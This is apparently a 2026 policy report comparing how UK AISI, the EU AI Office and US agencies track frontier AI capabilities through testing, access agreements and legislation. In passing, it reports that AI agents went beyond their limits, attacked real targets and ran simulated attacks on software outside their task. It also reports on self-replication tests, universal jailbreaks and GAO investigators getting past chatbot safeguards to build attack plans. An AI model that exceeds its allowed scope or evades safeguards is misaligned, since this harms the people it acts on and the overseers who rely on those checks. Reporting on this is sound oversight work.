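Experts disagree about how much this threatens oversight in the long run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if decentralised methods keep scaling. It also cites Mueller, a sceptic who thinks AI compute is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over the world's computers. Kryś and colleagues respond to the broader worry by arguing that better communication methods don't reduce the amount of compute a model needs. They add that the largest companies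 can adopt the same methods, so these companies will probably stay ahead and export controls on chips will still matter. Their argument is convincing for frontier models but weaker for models a few years behind, which may still be dangerous and which far more people could afford to train.

A government could watch for several signs without monitoring everyone's internet traffic:

- For linked data centres, officials can look at power contracts, building permits and new high-capacity fibre between a company's sites. Companies could also tell them which sites take part in the same training run.
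- For open networks, they can follow the public dashboards, software releases and blockchain records, and calculate each run's compute as it grows. The average number and type of chips matter more than the number of people who have signed up.
- Technical papers would show whether the methods work with hundreds of sites or at frontier size. A large company using DiLoCo for its main model would be strong evidence.
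- For hidden runs, Rahman favours a combination of chip registries, protection for whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. A decentralised run needs more chips than a centralised one to get the same result, which gives a registry more to detect.

### Open-weight models already spread abilities faster

Open-weight release is a far more important route than decentralised training for spreading AI abilities today, so it is a more immediate concern for officials who worry about powerful AI outside their agreements with companies. Open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in UK AISI's hacking tests, while the gap for Covenant-72B was more than two and a half years.

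Downloading an open-weight model also costs much less than training one. A criminal group that wants a capable model has little reason to organise a training run when a company has already paid for one and published the result. A government with a limited budget should therefore prioritise testing new open-weight models within days of their release, and spend much less on looking for secret training networks.

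Decentralised training would matter more if companies stopped publishing strong models. Kryś and colleagues point out that it could then become an alternative source of unrestricted models. Decentralised training can also build on published models, as it did in INTELLECT-2, where contributors trained one further. Reinforcement learning is the part of training that best suits scattered machines, and a group that starts with a strong open-weight model can skip the expensive pre-training. Testers who examine an open-weight model on publication day should therefore also test the versions other people later make from it.

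Officials could also lose the ability to test models on their own machines, as they can with open-weight models. Pluralis is working towards models that people can use through the network but nobody can extract from it. A government could only send questions to such a model, and there might be no company to ask for better access.

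## How well do the United Kingdom and the European Union track the frontier?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, but no law gives it a right to access them. In practice, its access depends on the US government as well as on AI companies. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, source code and access to a model, but it has held these powers only since August 2026 and is still preparing its own tests. The powers also may not cover a model that its developer never offers in Europe.

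### Money, people and software at UK AISI

Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes UK AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Ministers gave the original taskforce an initial £100 million in 2023. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement gives neither an annual budget nor the number of years the money has to last.

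Running a test costs little by comparison. A hundred successful runs on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest practice network, would cost about $17,000 in tokens at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. The institute's main constraint is probably finding people who can design such tests and interpret the results.

The AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, and the team was probably much larger by the end of 2025. *AISI Frontier AI Trends Report (2025)*, by D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, was the institute's first public analysis of trends and lists 66 names, though some of them may not be technical staff. The institute has had an office in San Francisco since 2024, opened partly to hire more researchers. Its leadership has changed quickly. Adam Beaumont had been there only a few months when he wrote the director's review of 2025, and Henry de Zoete was director by September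 2026.

The institute also gives away its testing software. Inspect, released in April 2024, lets a tester write prompts, give a model tools, run a long exchange and have another model grade the result. Several related programs have followed, including one for cyber tests. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that governments, companies and academics around the world use these programs. Shared software makes it easier for one tester to repeat another's work, and a government that is new to testing doesn't have to start from nothing.

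### What the Frontier AI Trends Report covered

The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on two years of tests, and by then the institute had tested more than 30 leading models. The UK government's factsheet on the report, *AI Security Institute* (2025), lists the main subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. According to Beaumont's summary, models had improved rapidly in cyber, biology, chemistry and software engineering, and their safeguards had also improved.

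In biology, the institute has found that AI greatly helps non-experts plan work with viruses, but this doesn't show that they could do the work in a laboratory.

The institute built a benchmark to study autonomy by testing for early signs of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and runs there. Such a test can show whether a model is able to do this, but not whether it would try in ordinary use.

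Safeguards have improved, but testers have still found ways around them. During 2025 the institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to attack the protections meant to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. Beaumont reported that this revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. In a separate exercise with the security company Grey Swan, testers identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, though the number partly reflects how hard they looked. Both exercises suggest that officials should not assume that a safeguard puts a dangerous ability out of reach.

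The work on human influence included an experiment on what makes AI persuasive, which had more than 76,000 participants and was published in *Science*. Persuasion depends on how people react, so researchers can't measure it with a quiz or a practice network. Few outside testers could afford a study of that size.

Parts of an annual report go out of date quickly. By February 2026 the institute had concluded that hacking ability was growing much faster than it had estimated shortly before the report was published. It has since published many separate results, including evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, a study of the tools agents use and an account of the July incident in which agents attacked real targets. These updates are more useful for urgent decisions, but the annual report better shows how different risks are developing together.

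### How Britain lost access to a model

The institute's agreements with developers are voluntary. The British government has signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and all three include commitments to work with the institute. A research partnership with Google DeepMind also includes shared data and joint work on monitoring chains of thought.

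For a long time these arrangements gave Britain early access to the strongest models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to have had access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

That September, the institute did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, says the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*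 that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He argued that the institute could test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". This is a reasonable defence, since a tester that sees every major advance can miss some minor versions without much harm. But someone has to examine a version to know that it is minor, and according to the institute's letter, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

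On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name them all, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The institute's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, suggest that access did return. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

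If the interruption lasted about six weeks, its direct harm was modest. With a doubling time of four months, the frontier time horizon would have grown by about a quarter in that time. A year without access would do far more harm, because the institute would have no recent models to check its tests on.

### From a finding to a minister

The institute's findings reach the rest of government through several channels. The institute works closely with defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber threats. In February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute also runs exercises that help national security officials plan for new AI capabilities. The April 2026 warning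 about Mythos showed that ministers could act on a result within days.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the institute's parent department. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office and created an AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI alongside it. This brings the testers closer to the prime minister. But the Cabinet Office also took over responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI, so the same part of government still both tests the technology and promotes it.

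The government has since funded more ways to act on the institute's findings. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the October Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate rogue agents, and £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will look for weaknesses in important computer systems. The institute, the NCSC and the digital department will also work out how to contain incidents involving agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. An existing monitoring service had already cut the time government bodies take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If models are learning to exploit such weaknesses within months, faster repairs are one of the most useful responses to a bad test result.

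Parliament has had more trouble getting the institute's attention. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, complained to de Zoete that it had asked for a meeting in July and got no confirmation until September. The institute then offered a date in the parliamentary recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament.

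### Is the institute independent of the companies?

The British government depends on AI companies for more than access for testing, which gives it reasons not to embarrass them. On the day it renamed the institute in 2025, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. Its planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

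In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, said that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the minister how the government had assessed it.

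None of this shows that the institute has softened a result. It has published findings that companies probably didn't want, such as rule-breaking by all five models in one study and Astra's simulated attacks on software outside its task. It also published an account of its own mistakes in July. The greater risk is that a company unhappy with its findings could stop sending it models.

### Should Britain put access into law?

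*UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) reports that when Labour took office in 2024, ministers planned an AI bill that would have made the institute an arm's-length body. Two years later, the institute still has no statutory power, and Parliament is pressing the government harder to change that.

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that British regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. Existing laws apply mainly once somebody uses a system, which leaves much of the responsibility with the user rather than the developer. The committee wants a statutory body that could test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky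 ones.

In November the Commons business committee proposed a different arrangement in *Guardrails for Growth*. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and block a release. The committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards, several of which limit what officials can learn about AI. For example, there is no legal right to access models, reporting near misses is not compulsory, and protection for whistleblowers is weak.

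Speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September called for the institute itself to be given a basis in law, according to Figueiredo's *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (2026). Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, has gone further with a private member's bill that would ban artificial superintelligence. The bill would also require the government to monitor resources that could be used to build it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

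The government has preferred to rely on existing regulators. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the AI minister told the human rights committee that the institute complements them by providing a deeper understanding of models before deployment. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and said the government would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents, using a cyber security bill already before Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied, in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Incident reporting might apply only to the organisations that agents attack.

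The UK government was due to answer the human rights committee by 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed with no commitments.

Lawyers at the firm Brabners warn in *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) that a single regulator might lack the specialist knowledge to oversee AI in fields as different as healthcare and law, and that a new act would take time to write. They also report that the technology sector worries heavy regulation could hold back innovation. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

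These objections apply much more strongly to a regulator for every use of AI than to a right to test the few most capable models. A narrow access law would affect only a handful of companies, and the institute already has the expertise to do the testing.

But such a law would not have solved the problem with Mythos 5.1. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Even if a model were on sale in Britain, its developer might face conflicting demands from the British and US governments. A law would help most when a company simply doesn't want to cooperate.

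### The EU's first requests for information

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that national authorities oversee most AI systems other than general-purpose models, so tracking the frontier falls mainly to the AI Office.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

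Accounts also differ on which companies were asked which questions. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first, about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, went to companies that included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second, about transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. But Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, had answered questions about safety and security. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, which may explain the discrepancy. If Mondaq is right, the figure of 30 is weak evidence of how closely the Commission is watching frontier capabilities.

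The requests to model developers were probably binding if the Office relied on Article 91, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 gives the Commission a separate power to request information about general-purpose models, and it can fine a provider that refuses. For some AI systems, according to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer a simple request, but the Office can fine them if they answer with false information.

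The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents went beyond their limits. A Commission spokesperson said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. On 11 October, about seven weeks after Mätzler's date, the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

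The Office can use these requests to learn about safety measures and test results that a company has kept private. To find out about an ability that the company has missed, it must test the model or hear from somebody who has noticed the ability.

It has opened new channels for such people. Staff and contractors of model providers can report a danger through a secure inbox, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. Members of the public can use a complaints form, but not to report breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

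### Preparing to test models in Brussels

The Commission doesn't want to rely only on what companies tell it. In September it said it was developing its own secure environments for testing models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. A scientific panel of 60 experts makes recommendations and gives the Office access to expertise it might struggle to hire, but the Office still needs engineers who can spend weeks building a test and reading an agent's logs.

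The Office is still consulting on how outside evaluators should work. It has published a report on their qualifications and independence, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. On 27 November it invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedding evaluators inside companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether these evaluators should have access to internal-only models and records of internal use, and whether they should be notified of new training methods. It also asks what they could publish and how long a company could delay publication.

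The answers to the Office's questions could make future inspections much more useful, especially for internal deployment. But the questions show that the Office has not yet settled how such an evaluation would work. The Commission's announcements up to early December describe preparations for testing but no completed evaluation of a frontier model.

Sobel, speaking for the British human rights committee, said that no country had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disagrees about the EU. She says that it has adequate tools to deal with AI systems that escape control and that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her position is easier to defend for models on the European market than for models that a company uses only internally, because lawyers dispute how far the AI Act applies to those.

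It is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will act. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a single fine.

### Coverage of reasoning models, agents and decentralised training

UK AISI has adapted its tests to reasoning models and agents, and the EU has the legal powers to examine both. Neither has given decentralised training the same attention.

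| Development | UK AISI | EU AI Office | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Studies how compute budgets change scores; works with Google DeepMind on monitoring chains of thought | Can demand the same access as a company's staff, which could include raw reasoning text | Reasoning that a model doesn't write down |
| AI agents | Practice networks, simulated attacks, studies of agents' tools | Has asked developers how they monitor released models; treats loss of control as a systemic risk | Agents that people run privately; use inside companies |
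| Decentralised training | Tests open-weight models, which people can train further | Counts a model's total compute, wherever the chips are | Open networks with no clear provider |

Neither Beaumont's ten achievements for 2025 nor the Commission's first enforcement steps cover decentralised training. This is reasonable for now, because models trained this way are far behind the frontier. UK AISI already tests open-weight models, while the EU can also place duties on their developers, since an open licence doesn't exempt a model from the rules on systemic risk.

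### How the two compare

Measured against the six requirements for tracking frontier AI, UK AISI is well ahead of the EU's AI Office in testing skill and trend analysis. The AI Office has a stronger right to information and can do more with it.

| Requirement | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Often early and deep, but voluntary | Strong in law, little used so far |
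| Skill in testing | Strong, with published results since 2024 | Still being built |
| Trend analysis | Strong for hacking; less precise for biology and persuasion | Can draw on forecasts that companies make under the Code |
| Staff and money | Strong for a public body | Good outside advice; needs its own capacity to run tests |
| Independence | Publishes awkward findings but needs companies' goodwill | Can compel companies, at the risk of friction with the United States |
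| Route to decisions | Quick access to ministers, who can't compel a developer | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The AI Office also has less control over when it can test models than its legal authority suggests. It has no general right to test every model before release, whereas UK AISI has often tested models at that stage by agreement. Because the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, the Office too would have had difficulty examining Mythos 5.1.

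The British taskforce took almost eight months to begin testing models before their release. If the AI Office took as long from September 2026, when it was already working on its test environments, it would be ready around May 2027. It could move faster by using Inspect and other public tools, but it would still have to build its own hard private tests. Britain's timetable is less certain because the Commons business committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session, but the government has not committed to giving anyone a legal right to test frontier models.

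## How well does the United States track the frontier?

American companies build most of the strongest AI models, so the US government could learn about new capabilities before any other government. It tests many models before release, and in September 2026 it asked companies not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had examined them. But its specialist testing body has a small budget and no legal powers, and the White House has stopped it from publishing its results. Security agencies now run a separate review under secret rules. People outside the government therefore have little evidence of how well the United States tracks the frontier.

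### A small testing body with its third name

The testing body is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. This autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. When Trump took office, many expected the centre to turn from safety towards speeding up AI, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

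The centre manages voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates foreign models and, in theory, coordinates federal agencies on AI risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no law sets out these responsibilities, so an administration can easily change or ignore them.

Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer puts the centre's total for this year at about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million federal loan, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the centre.

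The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also been acting director, so the centre has no full-time leader to negotiate with companies or defend it within the government.

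The American centre's staff have a strong reputation. In July they included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment. But the public has seen little of what they find. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. This is weak evidence about the centre's skill, because the companies or the government may have kept its findings private.

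### Access by agreement

The centre signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta, which also develops advanced models, was not among these companies.

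Developers often give the centre versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Experts from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre set up to study AI's national security risks. A pathogen specialist, for example, can spot a dangerous answer that a software engineer would miss. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

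Later that month the White House told the centre to take down its announcement of the new agreements. Removing the announcement didn't necessarily end the agreements, but it was an early sign that the centre no longer controlled what it could tell the public.

The centre has also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It doesn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because the models are open-weight. But the centre belongs to a department that promotes American business, and a finding that Chinese models are worse or less safe would help American companies. Outsiders therefore have good reason to check such results, and they can if the centre publishes its tasks, prompts and compute budgets. They also have reason to check whether the comparison is fair, because an American model behind an API may have filters that catch dangerous requests, while a downloaded model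 has only the safeguards that its developer trained into it.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Much of it concerns defending computer networks. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber security agency, CISA, 60 days to create a classified benchmark for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The National Law Review notes that NIST, which has traditionally set federal benchmarks for AI, has only a consultative role here.

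Under the order, a review would work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with the classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides whether it meets the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
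4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Early access gives the partners time to strengthen their defences.

A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, but if the model passes all of them, it is not enough to build a new one as hard as UK AISI's Zero Energy.

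The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The order also provides no new money. Because the threshold depends only on hacking ability, it could miss a model that is very good at helping someone make a biological weapon. The 30 days end when a developer releases a model to partners, so a model used only internally has no release date to prompt a review.

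Section 3 says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But the government has other powers. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Companies deciding whether to join a voluntary review know that the government can restrict their products.

The testing centre had little influence on those decisions. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and that Fall was briefed on its capabilities. But a struggle among senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders mainly determined the outcome. The US government can act on a dangerous model more quickly and forcefully than Britain can, but it may do so without relying on its own test results.

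### The framework remains secret

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, published on 3 August, reported that a White House official had confirmed the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents. More than a month later, the framework was still confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to disclose that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and called the process "productive".

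Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

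*White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the little-known blog Bot Mutiny, gives the fullest account of the refusal. It describes a letter of 30 October in which the government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total. One was the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government relied on exemptions for classified material, information that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. Protect Democracy had also asked who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government had for the scheme.

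### When and why the public reports stopped

In early June, about a week after Trump signed the order, officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. A Hindustan Times story from 10 June names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, which is compatible with the June date.

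The halt was supposed to last while agencies carried out the order. Some officials also saw it as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model testing. Others in the administration were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The centre kept testing models internally and working with other agencies, but the White House left it out of a section on AI threats in a national security memo published the same week.

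The official reason became less convincing after August, when the framework was finished. In November the centre still wasn't publishing its research.

The Associated Press also reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They described an informal arrangement, not a legal transfer of the centre, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but staff would find it harder to report an unwelcome result if their supervisors wanted a different one.

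### Should the testing be secret, and close to the president?

Publishing a hacking benchmark would help hostile states work out which attacks the government can detect, and developers could train on the questions. Secrecy may also make companies more willing to share valuable information about unreleased models.

Closer ties to the White House could help the centre too. Some people told the Associated Press that it might gain prominence and perhaps more money. Testers with direct access to the president's advisers can also warn them quickly, and the centre's experience with Mythos suggests it needs that ability.

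Critics say that under the current arrangement, nobody outside the executive branch can check its judgements. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress. Many security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure won't know the results either, although they have to defend against the models. Hickok also expects foreign governments to be reluctant to trust an American intelligence agency's assessment of AI systems they want to use.

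The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so an error could go unnoticed. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and companies can't currently tell how to qualify.

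The arguments for secrecy justify hiding test questions and details of how to carry out an attack. They are much weaker for the rules of the framework or a general summary of what a model can do. UK AISI regularly publishes how often models complete its practice attacks, but not the solutions. An American tester could do the same, and delay a report if a newly discovered weakness needed fixing first.

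### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, after reports of AI agents hacking other companies' systems, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord. The one-page accord commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Czech news site iDNES.cz lists the layers as internal controls to monitor what AI can do, internal teams to run them, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

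The auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Their audits could uncover useful information about models that companies use internally. But the reported commitments don't include sharing the findings with the government, and the administration hasn't said how it will check that companies keep their promises.

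Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Stephen Miller replaced Susie Wiles as chief of staff on 6 November, according to Law Street Media's *Who Doesn’t Like Stephen Miller?*.

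The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force also commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. The study will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability".

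The Force's most useful project for tracking AI may be a planned reporting system, to be built by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. AI companies would use it to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's leaders said they would not tolerate late notification, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting. It is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

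On 3 December officials met representatives of the six companies to set dates for the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor alignment and stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
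| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can see whether a company has announced its process. Outsiders can learn much less from them about whether the auditor has enough access or the standards are demanding. At the same meeting, officials repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies did not pose an immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. This suggests the government is following at least one important capability closely, though the White House statement gave only the assessment's conclusion.

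### A chemistry benchmark and a covert test

Some new evidence has reached the public despite the halt. This autumn Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, released DualChem, the first benchmark from a research agreement it made with the centre in February 2025. Its 600 chemistry questions could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Experts chose them, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

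Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. With 600 questions, the sampling margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between a typical model and the best. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit was low, although the researchers had expected them to.

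Scale says it has kept the questions private. However, Scale produced the scores itself, and unlike Hong and colleagues' trial in biology, they don't directly measure how much a model helps a beginner. The benchmark also took more than a year and a half to appear, a long time when models improve so quickly.

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT by posing as ordinary users. Investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to one about an attack on the electricity grid. GAO released its report on 18 November, and this account is based on a description of it by MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology.

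All four platforms applied safeguards, such as refusing requests or suspending accounts. The investigators got around them and obtained usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours. They then assembled attack plans, which GAO judged largely viable after doing research and surveillance and consulting experts.

The GAO test shows that determined users could defeat the safeguards on popular products, but not how much the AI contributed to the plans, because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where details in the plans had come from. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results couldn't support a ranking of the platforms. Even if each platform counted as one independent attempt, four successes out of four would be consistent with a true success rate as low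 as 40 per cent.

GAO used public products, so it didn't need an agreement with the companies. It also answers to Congress instead of the president, which makes it a valuable check on the administration as well as the companies. But it can't examine unreleased models this way, and it has no standing programme that would show a trend.

Neither test covered agents carrying out long tasks. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for tasks as simple as booking a flight. The centre has asked for public comment on how to deploy agents securely.

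### The United States against the six requirements

| Requirement | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Early access to leading models, often without safeguards | Voluntary; internal models depend on what companies offer |
| Skill in testing | Respected technical staff; experts from security agencies | Few recent results that outsiders can check |
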